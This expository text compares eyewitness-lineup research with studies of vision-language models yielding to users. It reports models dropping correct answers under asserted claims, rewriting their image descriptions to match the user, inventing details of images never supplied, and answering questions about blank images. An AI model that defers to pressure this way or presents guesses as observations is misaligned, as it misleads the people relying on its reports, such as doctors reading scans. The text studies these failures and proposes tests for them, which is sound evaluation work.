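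In 2014 Smalarz and Wells tested how feedback to witnesses affects the people who have to judge them. They filmed accurate and mistaken witnesses testifying and showed the films to other participants. When the witnesses had received no feedback, viewers believed 70% of the accurate ones and 36% of the mistaken ones. When the witnesses had been praised, viewers believed about 63% of each group. Cross-examination didn't help in a later experiment, although 84% of the praised witnesses admitted under questioning that the feedback might have influenced some of their testimony.

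This is why the pristine conditions require police to record a witness's confidence at once. The record should also include her account of how good her view was and how much attention she paid. Blind administration prevents immediate feedback, but a witness may learn later from a detective, another witness or news of the charges that she picked the suspect. Only a record made before then is protected from that feedback.

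A record of a witness's first statement may not help people who also see the later testimony. Smalarz filmed 120 witnesses making statements right after their choice. Staff who heard these statements, without knowing who was right, gave accurate witnesses higher ratings than mistaken ones, so the statements did contain useful information. But viewers who saw them alongside the later testimony were no better at telling accurate witnesses from mistaken ones. The test was inconclusive, because praising the witnesses had not impaired viewers' judgment in this experiment. Still, people who hear an early hesitant statement and a later confident one may not give more weight to the first.

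### When a user contradicts a model

Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, studied what models do when a user asserts a wrong answer. They tested five models on questions from four image datasets: 62 asking the time on a clock, 150 yes/no questions about pathology images, 150 mathematics problems with figures, and 100 questions about photographs that test for racial stereotypes. For each model, they kept only the questions it had answered correctly without pressure, which left between 214 and 308 of the 462.

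They then asserted a wrong answer in five ways. The claim came either in the first message, with the question, or as a reply to the model's correct answer. The table shows how often the five models switched to the wrong answer, on average.

| Kind of pressure | Wording before the wrong answer | Claim in the first message | Claim after the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | "The answer is" | 58% | 52% |
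| Authority | "As an expert in this field, I can confirm the answer is" | 45% | 35% |
| Social | "Everyone I have consulted agrees the answer is" | 40% | 41% |
| Belief | "I believe the correct answer is" | 30% | 33% |
| Conviction | "I am absolutely convinced the answer is" | 24% | 24% |

The bare statement worked best, although it gives the model no reason to trust the user. This may be because a model takes "The answer is no," placed directly after a question, as part of the task rather than somebody's opinion. Small changes in wording also mattered. On a subset of the questions, "It's" led to wrong answers 47% of the time and "The correct answer is" 68% of the time. With several wordings of each kind, statements and claims of expertise still ranked first and second, but the order of the other three was less certain.

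The models differed widely:

| Model | Statement, first message | All five kinds, first message | All five kinds, after first answer | Pathology, first message | Pathology, after first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 79% | 43% | 44% | 61% | 86% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 67% | 60% | 54% | 80% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 40% | 51% | 72% | 96% |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 53% | 37% | 11% | 74% | 27% |
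| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 31% | 17% | 24% | 26% | 59% |

Almost every model gave way most often on pathology questions, but Claude, Gemini and Grok almost never gave way on the stereotype questions. These models are smaller or older than the current leaders, so the rates are a better guide to what can go wrong than to how often the newest systems fail.

### When the account of the image changes too

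The models in this study wrote out their reasoning before answering, so Islam and colleagues could check whether the reasoning changed along with the answer. It nearly always did. Very few responses reasoned correctly from the image and then switched to the user's answer at the end. On the clock questions, the first sign of giving way was usually a new description of the image, with the model reading the hands differently from before. (Human annotators agreed only moderately about where in a response the change began, so this finding is tentative.)

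A witness who is praised misremembers how well she saw the culprit. These models went further and changed their description of a picture they could still access. The user then gets a wrong answer with a matching description, which looks like independent support for it.

To test whether the altered reasoning caused the wrong answer, the researchers took questions on which a model had given in to all five kinds of pressure. They left the user's claim in place, replaced the model's reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written without pressure, and let it write only the final answer. On the mathematics problems, 79% of 144 responses returned to the correct answer. The rate was about 95% for Gemini and Grok and 50% for GPT-5.4-Mini. On the pathology questions, only 31% of 102 responses returned to the correct answer.

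On the mathematics problems, the wrong answers mostly followed from the altered reasoning. When the reasoning was restored, the models may simply have completed the answer it implied, without looking at the image again. The pathology answers depend less on a chain of steps, which may be why restoring the reasoning helped less. In those cases, the models often accepted the user's claim over their own correct reasoning.

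### Persuasion over several turns

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) used longer arguments in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* They selected 920 multiple-choice questions about photographs that all 11 of their models had answered correctly. For each question, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote messages supporting a plausible wrong option, using repetition, a logical argument, claimed expertise or emotional language. In one photograph the highest bird is flying, but the logical message described it as perched, citing folded wings and a lack of motion blur.

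After one message, accuracy fell from 100% to an average of 52%. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 85% of its answers, GPT-4o kept 70% and GPT-4o-mini kept only 16%. Doing well on the original task did not guarantee resistance to persuasion. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered 87% of the unfiltered questions correctly, but after four rounds of persuasion it kept only 18% of its correct answers.

The first message caused most of the decline, and accuracy usually fell by less than 10 percentage points after the second round. Gemini 2.5 Pro ended at 79% and GPT-4o at 67%. The researchers stopped arguing about a question once the model had abandoned the correct answer, so these figures count that question as wrong and don't show whether the model would later have returned to the correct answer.

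They also measured internal confidence in InternVL3-8B, an open model. When it kept the right answer, its confidence in that answer was above 99% in 85% of cases before the persuasion, but in only 39% after four rounds. When it switched to the wrong answer, its initial confidence in that answer had been below 25% in 99% of cases. After four rounds, 29% of those wrong answers were in the highest confidence band. Its confidence after persuasion could therefore mislead a user by making some correct answers look doubtful and some wrong ones look certain.

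Telling the models to examine the image carefully and answer from what it shows helped a little. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy after one message rose from 16% to 23%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 85% to 89%. All 11 models are at least a generation old, and the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning, so current systems may resist pressure better.

### When a model should give way

A model should sometimes change its answer when a user disagrees, because users are often right. Someone who took a photograph may know what is in it, and a pathologist's opinion of a slide is good evidence. Changing the answer is a mistake only if the model gives the user's claim more weight than it deserves.

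Bayes' theorem provides a standard for this. Suppose a question has two options. The model believes its answer with probability *p*, and a user who is right with probability *r* claims the opposite. If the user's errors are independent of the model's, the odds that the model's answer is correct become

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-r}{r}$$

If a model is 90% confident in its answer, the odds that it is right are 9 to 1. If a user who is right 80% of the time says the answer is wrong, those odds fall by a factor of 4, to 2.25 to 1, or about 69%. The model should keep its answer but become less confident. It should switch only if the user's reliability is higher than the model's original confidence.

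Repeating the claim should change nothing, because the user has supplied no new evidence. A model that mistakenly treated the second assertion as an independent opinion would divide its odds by 4 again, leaving 0.56 to 1, or 36%, and would switch its answer. A new argument may deserve some weight if the model can check it against the image.

By this standard, some of the reversals on pathology questions are defensible. The models had answered only about 53% to 66% of these yes/no questions correctly, when guessing would give 50%. A model that can reliably answer 26% of the questions and guesses the rest will score 63%, but more than half of its correct answers will be lucky guesses, so selecting questions it answered correctly once will include many it can't answer reliably. If an answer has a 63% chance of being right and a user who is right 80% of the time disagrees, that chance falls to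 30%, so the model should switch.

The results partly fit this explanation. The models yielded less often on 126 questions that all five had answered correctly, which were probably easier. The share of responses in which Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning yielded to a claim in the first message fell from 44% to 24%, and Gemini's share fell from 18% to 6%.

But other results are hard to reconcile with sensible updating. An anonymous assertion changed more answers than an expert's, though it should not carry more weight. Grok changed its answer on 74% of the pathology questions when the claim came with the question and on 27% when it came afterwards, although the image and the claim were the same. The later claim might deserve slightly more weight, because the user still disagrees after reading the model's answer, but it had much less effect.

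The photograph questions are an even clearer case, because all 11 models had found them easy. If a model is justifiably 99% sure, disagreement from a user who is right 80% of the time should lower its confidence only to 96%. InternVL3-8B began above 99% on most of the questions where it went on to defend its answer, so some loss of confidence was reasonable, but it lost more than such a user's disagreement could justify. A model that can see a flying bird has no good reason to become nearly certain of a wrong option.

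### Correct hints and wrong hints

If every user claim in a test is wrong, a model that ignores users completely gets the best score. Rahman, Anwar and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *PENDULUM* by also testing correct hints. They asked five models about 2,000 questions on 751 images, including camouflaged objects, confusing perspectives and visual puzzles. Each question appeared once with no hint, once with a correct hint such as "I see a dog there," and once with a wrong one.

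The last two columns of this table are approximate because they are calculated from rounded results. They show how often a correct hint fixed a wrong answer and how often a wrong hint spoiled a right one.

| Model | Accuracy, no hint | Accuracy, correct hint | Accuracy, wrong hint | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73% | 81% | 73% | 41% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% | 82% | 67% | 45% | 11% |
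| Qwen-VL-Max | 65% | 80% | 50% | 49% | 26% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 52% | 61% | 46% | 29% | 25% |
| Janus-Pro 7B | 48% | 69% | 28% | 46% | 48% |

A model that weighs a hint against the image should accept correct hints much more often than wrong ones. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Janus-Pro followed both about equally often, so the image seems to have had little influence on whether it accepted a hint. (GPT-5's accuracy with wrong hints is identical to its accuracy with none in every category of image, which may be an error in the published table. The 7% comes from a separate measure.)

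Even a suggestible model can become more accurate on average if its users are usually right. Correct hints raised Qwen-VL-Max's accuracy by 15 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by 15, so hints helped overall if more than half were correct. Hints helped Gemini 2.5 Pro overall if more than about 27% were correct.

A hint can make a model's answer more accurate but still useless to the person who gave the hint. On the puzzle images, Qwen-VL-Max was right 43% of the time without a hint, 100% with a correct hint and 3% with a wrong one. If a user who is right 80% of the time gives it hints, it will be right about 81% of the time, but only because it repeats what the user said, so the user learns almost nothing from its agreement. Someone who wants a second opinion on an image needs the model's answer from before they shared their own, even if its later answer is more accurate.

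### Telling a model that it was right

The closest equivalent of the praise experiments would be to tell a model that its answer was correct and see whether its confidence changes. None of these three studies did this, so they don't show whether praise inflates a model's confidence in its reports of images. Islam and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues tested only contradiction, and *PENDULUM* gave its correct hints before the model answered.

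We have reason to expect that it would, since a model generates its stated confidence from the whole conversation, including any praise. Some increase would be correct. If a user who is right 80% of the time confirms an answer that the model is 90% sure of, the odds that the answer is right rise from 9:1 to 36:1, or 97%. But the extra confidence comes from the user, so a colleague who later reads "97% sure" in a report, next to the user's own opinion, will count that opinion twice.

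A proper test would copy the design of Wells and Bradfield. The experimenter would collect a model's wrong answers about images, reply "Good, that's correct" to half of them and say nothing about the others. The experimenter would then ask the model how confident it had been when it first answered and how clear the image was. Both questions are about the time before the feedback, so any difference between the groups would be a distortion, not a reasonable response to new evidence.

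### What a fresh context repairs

Recording a model's first answer is easy because the conversation preserves it. The user needs to ask how confident the model is at the same time, and save both the answer and the confidence before replying. If the first question was neutral, the saved answer remains the best record of what the model reported from the image alone, even if the user then argues with the model.

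A new conversation removes the user's objections, any praise and the model's own earlier concessions. Islam and colleagues counted an answer as lost only if the model had answered correctly when asked the question without the claim. Some of those correct answers were lucky guesses, though, so a new conversation won't always recover them.

Starting a new conversation doesn't help if the user repeats the claim in it. When the claim was in the first message of a new conversation, the models still gave the wrong answer 39% of the time, averaged over all five kinds of pressure, compared with 37% when the claim came after the first answer. A doctor who opens a new chat, uploads a scan and writes that a colleague has already ruled out a fracture is still putting pressure on the model. For Grok 4.2, this would be worse than continuing the old conversation, since it gave way 37% of the time to claims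 in the first message and 11% of the time to claims made after it had answered.

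## Checks that reveal guessing: fillers, absent targets and missing images

Asking a neutral question in a fresh context keeps the user's opinion out of a model's answer, but the answer may still be a guess. Guesses are hard to recognize because some are right, and both people and models can state them confidently. Lineups expose guessing by giving a guesser several ways to be visibly wrong. The same approach works for models, and the most revealing check is to ask the question without the image.

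### What fillers do, and when they fail

Suppose 60 witnesses with no memory of the culprit each pick someone from a fair lineup of six. About 10 will pick the suspect and 50 will pick a filler. The police can't tell whether any one of the 10 was guessing, but the 50 known errors show that guessing was common.

This works only if a guesser has no reason to prefer the suspect. If the witnesses described a bearded man and only the suspect has a beard, all 60 guessers may pick him, and none of their guesses will show up as errors. Psychologists check for this with mock witnesses, who know only the description. A lineup's functional size is the number of mock witnesses divided by the number who pick the suspect. If 20 out of 60 pick him, the functional size is 3, so the lineup protects him no better than a fair lineup of three. In the Houston field study, mock witnesses picked the suspect 18%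 of the time, which gives a functional size of about 5.6.

An unfair lineup also makes any estimate based on fillers unreliable. The 96% accuracy calculated from Houston's high-confidence filler choices assumes that innocent suspects attracted only a sixth of all mistaken choices. If they had attracted half, the same 17 filler choices would imply that 17 of the 71 suspects chosen were innocent, and the estimate would fall to 76%.

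### The warning that the culprit may be absent

A witness who assumes that the culprit is in the lineup may pick whoever looks most like him. The warning that the culprit may be absent makes "none of them" an acceptable answer. In the signal-detection model, it raises the threshold for picking anyone.

The table shows the effect for a fair lineup of six, assuming memory signals average 2 for the culprit and 0 for everyone else, with a standard deviation of 1.

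| | Threshold of 1 | Threshold of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Picks someone when the culprit is absent | 65% | 34% |
| Picks the innocent suspect | 11% | 6% |
| Picks the culprit when he is present | 73% | 64% |
| Suspect accuracy, with equal numbers of each lineup | 87% | 92% |

The higher threshold prevents nearly half of the false identifications and loses about one in eight of the correct ones.

Experiments support this. Nancy Steblay's 1997 meta-analysis found that the warning greatly reduced mistaken choices from lineups without the culprit and had little effect on correct identifications. Steven Clark re-examined the evidence in 2005 and concluded that the warning also reduces correct identifications somewhat, as the model predicts.

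### Innocent suspects found by face search

Police now find some suspects by searching a large gallery of photographs for the face that best matches a camera image. If the culprit isn't in the gallery, the search still returns someone, and the larger the gallery, the more closely that person is likely to resemble the culprit. In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when this person is put in a lineup.

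In one experiment, 104 students learned a man's face by studying one photograph and then sorting eight others into pictures of him and pictures of other men. After a short break, they viewed six photographs one at a time and could reject all six. One showed the "suspect", who was either the man himself or the best match to him from a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 booking photographs. The other five showed fillers, who stayed the same.

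| The suspect was | Chose the suspect | Chose a filler | Chose nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| The culprit | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Best match from 500 photographs | 8% | 32% | 60% |
| Best match from 5,000 | 9% | 34% | 57% |
| Best match from about 24,000 | 20% | 42% | 38% |

The lookalike received about a fifth of all choices with the two smaller galleries, close to the one-sixth expected in a fair lineup. He received almost a third with the largest, so a lineup of six protected him about as well as a fair lineup of three would. If half of all suspects were guilty, 87% of the suspects chosen would be guilty with the smallest gallery and 73% with the largest.

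Argueta and colleagues also conclude that larger galleries make witnesses more confident in their mistakes, but the evidence for this is weaker. As the gallery grew, the average confidence of people who picked someone was 5.8, 5.4 and 6.2 on a scale from 1 to 10. Only the difference between the last two was significant, and the averages include people who picked fillers. When the culprit was present, the average was 7.5, so confidence was still somewhat informative.

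The main result rests on 21 choices of a lookalike and only a few culprits, so its exact size is uncertain. Real searches use much larger galleries, such as the roughly 49 million photographs searched in the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested. The fillers in the experiment ranked 21st to 25th in similarity in the 5,000-photograph gallery, and none was likely to resemble the culprit as much as the best match among 24,000. Taking fillers from near the top of the same search would make the lineup fairer, if the police could establish that those people were innocent.

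Indiana police may no longer hold a lineup for a suspect identified by facial recognition unless they have other evidence against that person. This should raise the share of lineups in which the suspect is guilty, whatever the fillers look like.

### The same checks for a model

A user can build a lineup for a VLM. Suppose an investigator has a blurry photograph of a car and suspects that its license plate is KLM 482. Asking "Is this KLM 482?" is like a showup because it offers only one candidate, and a model that tends to agree will say yes. The investigator could instead list KLM 482 with five similar, invented plates and add "none of these." A model that guessed would then pick the suspected plate at most about one time in six, as long as the invented plates fit the visible shapes equally well.

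| Check on a witness | Equivalent for a model | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Fillers | Options the user knows are wrong | The model picks one |
| A culprit-absent lineup | A question about something absent from the image | The model reports it as present |
| "None of them" | "None of these" or "no image was provided" | The model rarely picks it when it is correct |
| Mock witnesses | The question without its image | The model answers as well as before |

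Models have the most trouble with absent objects when the rest of the image makes those objects likely. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) edited an essential part out of each picture and asked models whether it was visible. Commercial models had recognized the part in 93% to 98% of the original pictures, but they often reported it as visible after it was removed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest accuracy, at 44%. Models show a similar weakness when a question presupposes an absent lookalike, such as a magazine when the picture shows a newspaper.

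Giving models a suitable option to decline helps some much more than others. *SalArt-VQA* (2026) removed the images from 950 multiple-choice questions about visible defects and added the option "no image was provided." GPT-5.4 chose it every time, while Claude Opus 4.6 chose it 32% of the time and otherwise picked an answer about the missing image. The wording of such an option also mattered for one of the small models tested on foggy images.

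### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

Testing a model without the image is like using mock witnesses, because the model knows only what the question reveals. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent models 200 questions about images in 20 categories, such as chest X-rays, license plates and paintings, with no image attached. They call a response a mirage if it describes the nonexistent image without any sign of doubt. The models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages over 60% of the time on average.

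The invented details were often precise. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas license plate reading BYR 3342. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described a kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. In another test, the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a medical image, falsely stating that one was attached. Its answers leaned toward disease, including heart attacks and melanoma.

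An instruction to rely on "the visual evidence in the data" raised the mirage rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. Mirages were less common in ordinary chat applications than through the programming interfaces that businesses use, but mentioning an attachment raised the rate in chat applications too. An automated system is therefore especially risky if it still mentions an attachment after the upload has failed.

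The same paper measured how well models do on standard image tests without the images:

$$\text{mirage score}=\frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}}$$

Across four models and six benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues report that models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. Their counts of correct answers for three of the benchmarks give lower scores, especially for Gemini 3 Pro:

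| Benchmark | GPT-5.1, without and with images | Score | Gemini 3 Pro, without and with images | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 44%, 62% | 71% | 32%, 69% | 47% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 44%, 66% | 67% | 38%, 78% | 49% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 48%, 76% | 63% | 45%, 81% | 55% |

The score also includes lucky guesses. The MMMU-Pro questions had four options, so random choices would be right 25% of the time. Subtracting this from both of GPT-5.1's figures leaves 23 points without images and 51 with them. The model therefore kept about 45% of its above-chance accuracy without the images, which is still a lot for a test of vision.

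Some of this accuracy comes from patterns in the questions, much as mock witnesses who never saw the crime can pick the suspect out of a biased lineup. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 chest X-ray questions with the images removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading image models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

GPT-5.1's accuracy fell on all three benchmarks in the table when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. They suggest that a model behaving as if it has an image draws on patterns that it doesn't use when openly guessing. They tested this on only one model, and the new instruction may have changed its answers in other ways. Still, benchmark designers often ask a model to guess in order to find questions that don't need their image, and this result means they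 probably miss some.

### Blank images and why models answer anyway

A model given a black image could at least recognize that the image is useless. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) showed nine open models a black image with each of 1,000 questions. They measured whether the image raised the probability of sentences such as "The image is completely black" by a factor of at least about 4.5 per token, and whether it noticeably changed the model's probabilities for its next tokens. They also recorded whether the model answered or refused.

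| Result | Share of 9,000 cases |
|---|---|
| The blank hardly registered | 5.6% |
| It registered but hardly changed the probabilities | 18.6% |
| It registered and changed them, and the model answered anyway | 28.1% |
| It registered and changed them, and the model refused | 47.8% |

Hong and Quan call the third result "visual sycophancy," although no user was pressing for an answer. An earlier version of their paper put it at 75.9% because their test had counted many explicit refusals as answers, and they have withdrawn that figure. When answers from the first two groups are included, the models committed to an answer about a black image in 47% of cases.

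Readers of these answers would usually not have noticed a problem. In a small sample of the third group, 20 of 25 responses gave no sign that the image was blank.

In two model families, the third result was more common in larger models, rising from 26% to 40% in Qwen2.5-VL and from 34% to 48% in Llama 3.2. But the newer Qwen3-VL models refused in 93% and 98% of cases and almost never produced the third result. Hong and Quan suspect that a change in the later stages of training caused this, but they could not isolate it.

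A model that passes the blank-image test may still fail to notice a wrong image. When Hong and Quan showed the two Qwen3-VL models a black image, the models made up answers in only 5% and 1% of cases. When the image was an unrelated photograph, in 12% and 14% of cases they reported objects that the question implied but the photograph didn't show.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, offer an explanation based on how models learn. Training rewards a model for predicting the answer *A* from the question *Q* and the image *V*. The most that using the image can improve its score is

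$$I(A;V\mid Q)=H(A\mid Q)-H(A\mid Q,V)$$

where *H* is the uncertainty that remains about the answer. Suppose the image always settles a yes/no question. If the two answers are equally common, the image is worth 1 bit of information. If 90% of the answers are "yes," it is worth only 0.47 bits, so a model that ignores it loses much less. Ordinary training data also contain few missing or mismatched images, so models rarely practice declining to answer.

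Their experiments support the second part of this explanation. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B questions with blank or wrong images, and it gave unsupported answers 45% of the time. Further training on correct images alone raised this to 96%. When they also trained it to decline questions with blank or wrong images, the rate fell to 6%, but the model then declined 22% of questions with correct images, up from 2% originally.

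### Whether the newest models still do this

Models released later in 2026 vary widely. In *Science Edge Evaluation*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 questions about laboratory images, such as spectra and microscope pictures, and then repeated the test without the images. The last column shows how often a model reported that the image was missing and gave no answer.

| Model | Correct with images | Correct without images | Cited the missing image |
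|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.9% | 31.4% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.7% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 44.2% | 24.5% | 8.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 37.0% | 12.8% | 51.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30.6% | 20.9% | 3.0% |
| Intern-S1 Pro | 16.3% | 15.6% | 0.5% |

The last column averaged 9.2% across all 28 models. The best models did far better than most older models in the study, but even GPT-6 Astra cited the missing image in fewer than half of its responses.

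These rates can't be compared directly with the mirage rate of over 60%. The prompt instructed models to read the images and provide the correct answer, which encouraged them to answer. A model that mentioned the missing image and then guessed counted as having answered, so a low rate doesn't prove that the model described an imaginary picture. Safety filters also blocked many of Claude Opus 5.5's responses, including 500 when the images were present, so its row is hard to interpret.

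Gemini 4 Argon's accuracy fell by 24 percentage points without the images, so it must have used them for many questions. Intern-S1 Pro's accuracy fell by less than one point, so its score on this benchmark is almost no evidence that it can read laboratory images.

### A short protocol

Ahmed and colleagues ask each question with the right image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of another kind. A hospital could adapt this to check whether a model can read wrist X-rays. It would collect 100 or more X-rays with known fractures, ask which bone is broken, and offer five bones and "none of these." Each question would go through four steps, each in a fresh context:

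1. Show the right X-ray.
2. Show the right X-ray but replace the correct bone with another wrong one, so that "none of these" is correct.
3. Ask the original question with no image, and again with a black one.
4. Ask the original question with another patient's X-ray that shows a different fracture.

| Pattern over many questions | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Accurate in step 1, declines in step 3, reports the new fracture in step 4 | The answers depend on the image |
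| Nearly as accurate in step 3 as in step 1 | The questions give the answers away |
| Often picks a wrong bone in step 2 | The model settles for the closest option |
| Declines in step 3 but gives the original answer in step 4 | It notices a missing image but not a mismatched one |
| Often declines in step 1 | It is too cautious to be useful |

The hospital should compare rates rather than single answers, because a model choosing among five bones will sometimes name the right one by luck. The hospital can estimate how often this happens from the errors in step 1. If the model picks a wrong bone 20 times and guesses evenly among the five, it has probably also guessed right about five times. As with an unfair lineup, this estimate is too low if some of the wrong bones are easy to rule out.

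Step 4 needs a similar image because obvious mismatches are easier to catch. Ahmed and colleagues trained 10 models to decline, some more than once, producing 15 versions. Every version still gave unsupported answers most often when the wrong image was of the same kind as the right one. A hospital is also more likely to mix up two wrist X-rays than to attach an unrelated picture.

Step 1 matters because a model can pass the other steps by refusing everything. When Ahmed and colleagues told Qwen2.5-VL-7B to abstain if the image did not support an answer, unsupported answers fell from 45% to 7%, but the model refused to answer 38% of valid questions. Telling it to answer directly raised unsupported answers to 90%. The hospital should therefore run the protocol with the exact prompt it plans to use.

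### Whether a correct guess is good enough

An answer can be correct without adding any information from the image. A doctor who knows that most patients with a certain injury have a broken wrist can predict a fracture without seeing the X-ray, and will usually be right.

Suppose 90% of the patients sent for an X-ray have a fracture. Model A ignores the images and always answers "fracture." Model B uses them and is right for 90% of patients with a fracture and 90% of those without. Both models are right 90% of the time. Model A gives the same answer whether or not there is a fracture, so after its answer the chance of a fracture is still 90%. Model B is nine times as likely to answer "fracture" when there is one, so that answer raises the odds from 9:1 to 81:1, a chance of about 99%. If Model B answers "no fracture," the chance falls to 50%, so the doctor has reason to look again.

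A model can also reasonably use expectations to read an image, as a person uses the rest of a sentence to make out a smudged word. Its answer still counts as a report if a clear image of a different word would have changed it.

A model does more harm by presenting a prediction as an observation than by getting it from context. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) propose that a model producing a mirage sometimes answers from clues in the text and sometimes forms an internal representation of a false image and answers from that. They found patterns in two open models that fit this idea but have not shown that those patterns cause the answers. Either way, a model that answers "fracture" and describes a crack in an X-ray it never received gives the doctor a false reason to believe the answer, even if the patient does have a fracture.

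A user who wants both kinds of answer can give the model the patient's history and ask for the most likely finding, then provide the X-ray in a fresh context and ask a neutral question. If the two answers differ, the image probably changed the model's answer, and looking at the X-ray matters most in these cases.

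## Blind questioning and independent second reports

Fillers expose guessing only if the witness can't tell which person the police suspect. An officer who knows can reveal the suspect's identity without asking a leading question, for example by smiling when the witness reaches the suspect's photograph. Blind administration, one of the pristine conditions, prevents this. A lineup is double-blind if neither the witness nor the administrator knows who the suspect is, and single-blind if the administrator knows and the witness doesn't.

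### How administrators steer witnesses

Palo Alto University's *Foresight in Blind Line-up Procedures*, which summarizes a 2017 review by Margaret Kovera and Andrew Evelo, describes how an officer can steer a witness, often without meaning to. He tells her to take her time when she pauses at the suspect, but reminds her to look at all the photographs when she pauses at a filler. If the second photograph shows the suspect and she hesitates between it and the third, he asks what looks familiar about the second.

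Greathouse and Kovera (2008), in *Instruction Bias and Lineup Presentation Moderate the Effects of Administrator Knowledge*, tested 234 witness-administrator pairs. Administrators who knew which lineup member was the suspect gave more hints than blind administrators, who did not know. The rate at which witnesses picked guilty suspects, divided by the rate for innocent ones, was twice as high with blind administrators. If half of all suspects were guilty, for example, raising this ratio from 4 to 8 would raise the accuracy of suspect identifications from 80% to 89%.

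Kovera and Evelo conclude that steering mainly affects witnesses who would otherwise have picked a filler. Because filler picks are known errors, steering also hides evidence of guessing. In the earlier example of 60 guessing witnesses, if hints moved 20 of the 50 filler choices to the suspect, the police would see 30 identifications of the suspect and 30 known errors, instead of 10 and 50.

Charman and Quiroz (2016), in *Blind Sequential Lineup Administration Reduces Both False Identifications and Confidence*, randomly assigned 312 students to be witnesses or administrators and secretly filmed the lineups. When administrators knew which person was the suspect, witnesses made more false identifications but no more correct ones, and they were more confident in the false ones. The films showed these administrators smiling more often while the witness looked at the suspect's photograph. Recording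 the witness's confidence immediately after the choice doesn't solve this problem, because the hint comes before the choice.

The results of the two experiments differ on when steering matters. Greathouse and Kovera found the largest effect when witnesses saw all the photographs together and the instructions were biased. Charman and Quiroz found an effect with photographs shown one at a time and unbiased instructions. Before Charman and Quiroz's experiment, Gronlund and colleagues thought, in *Conducting an Eyewitness Lineup*, that the case for blind lineups rested more on the success of blind testing in other fields than on direct evidence. The direct evidence is still limited, but blinding takes few resources and the known effects of steering are harmful.

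A blind administrator can still influence a witness by accident. In *Presumed-Blind Lineup Administrators Can Influence Eyewitnesses' Identification Decisions and Confidence* (2021), witnesses knew that the administrator did not know who the suspect was. Remarks such as "It seems like you keep coming back to Number 2" still changed their choices and their confidence. Lindsay and Mah (2021), in *Eyewitness Identification can be Studied in Social Contexts Online with Large Samples*, therefore see merit in having a computer run the lineup, which removes the conversation.

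### What blindness means for a model

What a user knows can affect a VLM's answer only through the input, not through cues such as a smile, so even a user with a strong expectation can ask blindly by leaving it out. A blind prompt contains the image and a neutral question. It omits the theory of the case, any earlier diagnosis and the hoped-for answer. Software can reintroduce this information without the user noticing, for example by attaching a patient's records or passing on a file name such as "fracture_left_wrist."

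Users can also undo the benefit of a blind prompt by repeating the question only when they dislike the answer. If a model reports a fracture in 30% of runs on an ambiguous X-ray, a user who hopes for a fracture and stops at the first such report has a 66% chance of getting one within three tries (1 − 0.7³). Users can prevent this by choosing the number of runs in advance and keeping every answer.

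### The same X-ray with different text

Misleading background text can change a model's reading even if nobody in the conversation asserts an answer. In *MC-CXR*, Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) asked ten VLMs to choose one of 12 findings for each of 240 chest X-rays, first with the X-ray alone and then with accurate or misleading text added. A radiologist wrote the misleading text to suggest a particular wrong finding.

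With the X-ray alone, the models were right 24% of the time on average. The last two columns show how often they abandoned a correct answer after receiving the text.

| Text added | Correct, accurate text | Correct, misleading text | Correct answers lost, accurate text | Correct answers lost, misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the scan | 30% | 18% | 31% | 46% |
| Earlier report | 33% | 13% | 28% | 61% |
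| Draft note on this scan | 66% | 9% | 13% | 78% |

Some of these changes reflect unstable answers, since the models lost 13% to 31% of their correct answers even when the added text was accurate. Random choice would be right 8% of the time, so some of the correct answers were also lucky guesses. But when the models changed a lucky guess, their new answers would be spread across the other findings, and 85% of the correct answers lost after a misleading draft note changed to the finding the note suggested. Misleading images had a less specific effect. When the researchers added another patient's earlier X-ray, the models lost 36% of their correct answers, but only 18% of those changed to the finding the X-ray was meant to suggest.

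*Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler task. Models had to classify chest X-rays as normal or abnormal, and half of the 1,000 cases were normal.

| Input | GPT-5 correct | Gemini 3 Pro correct |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray and the patient's own text | 83% | 83% |
| The text alone | 83% | 83% |
| The X-ray alone | 67% | 68% |
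| X-ray with text from a patient with the opposite diagnosis | 18% | 17% |

A model that ignored the X-ray would score 83% with the right text and 17% with the opposite text, and the actual scores were almost exactly these. Both models could get some information from an X-ray alone, but hardly any of it affected their answers when they also had text.

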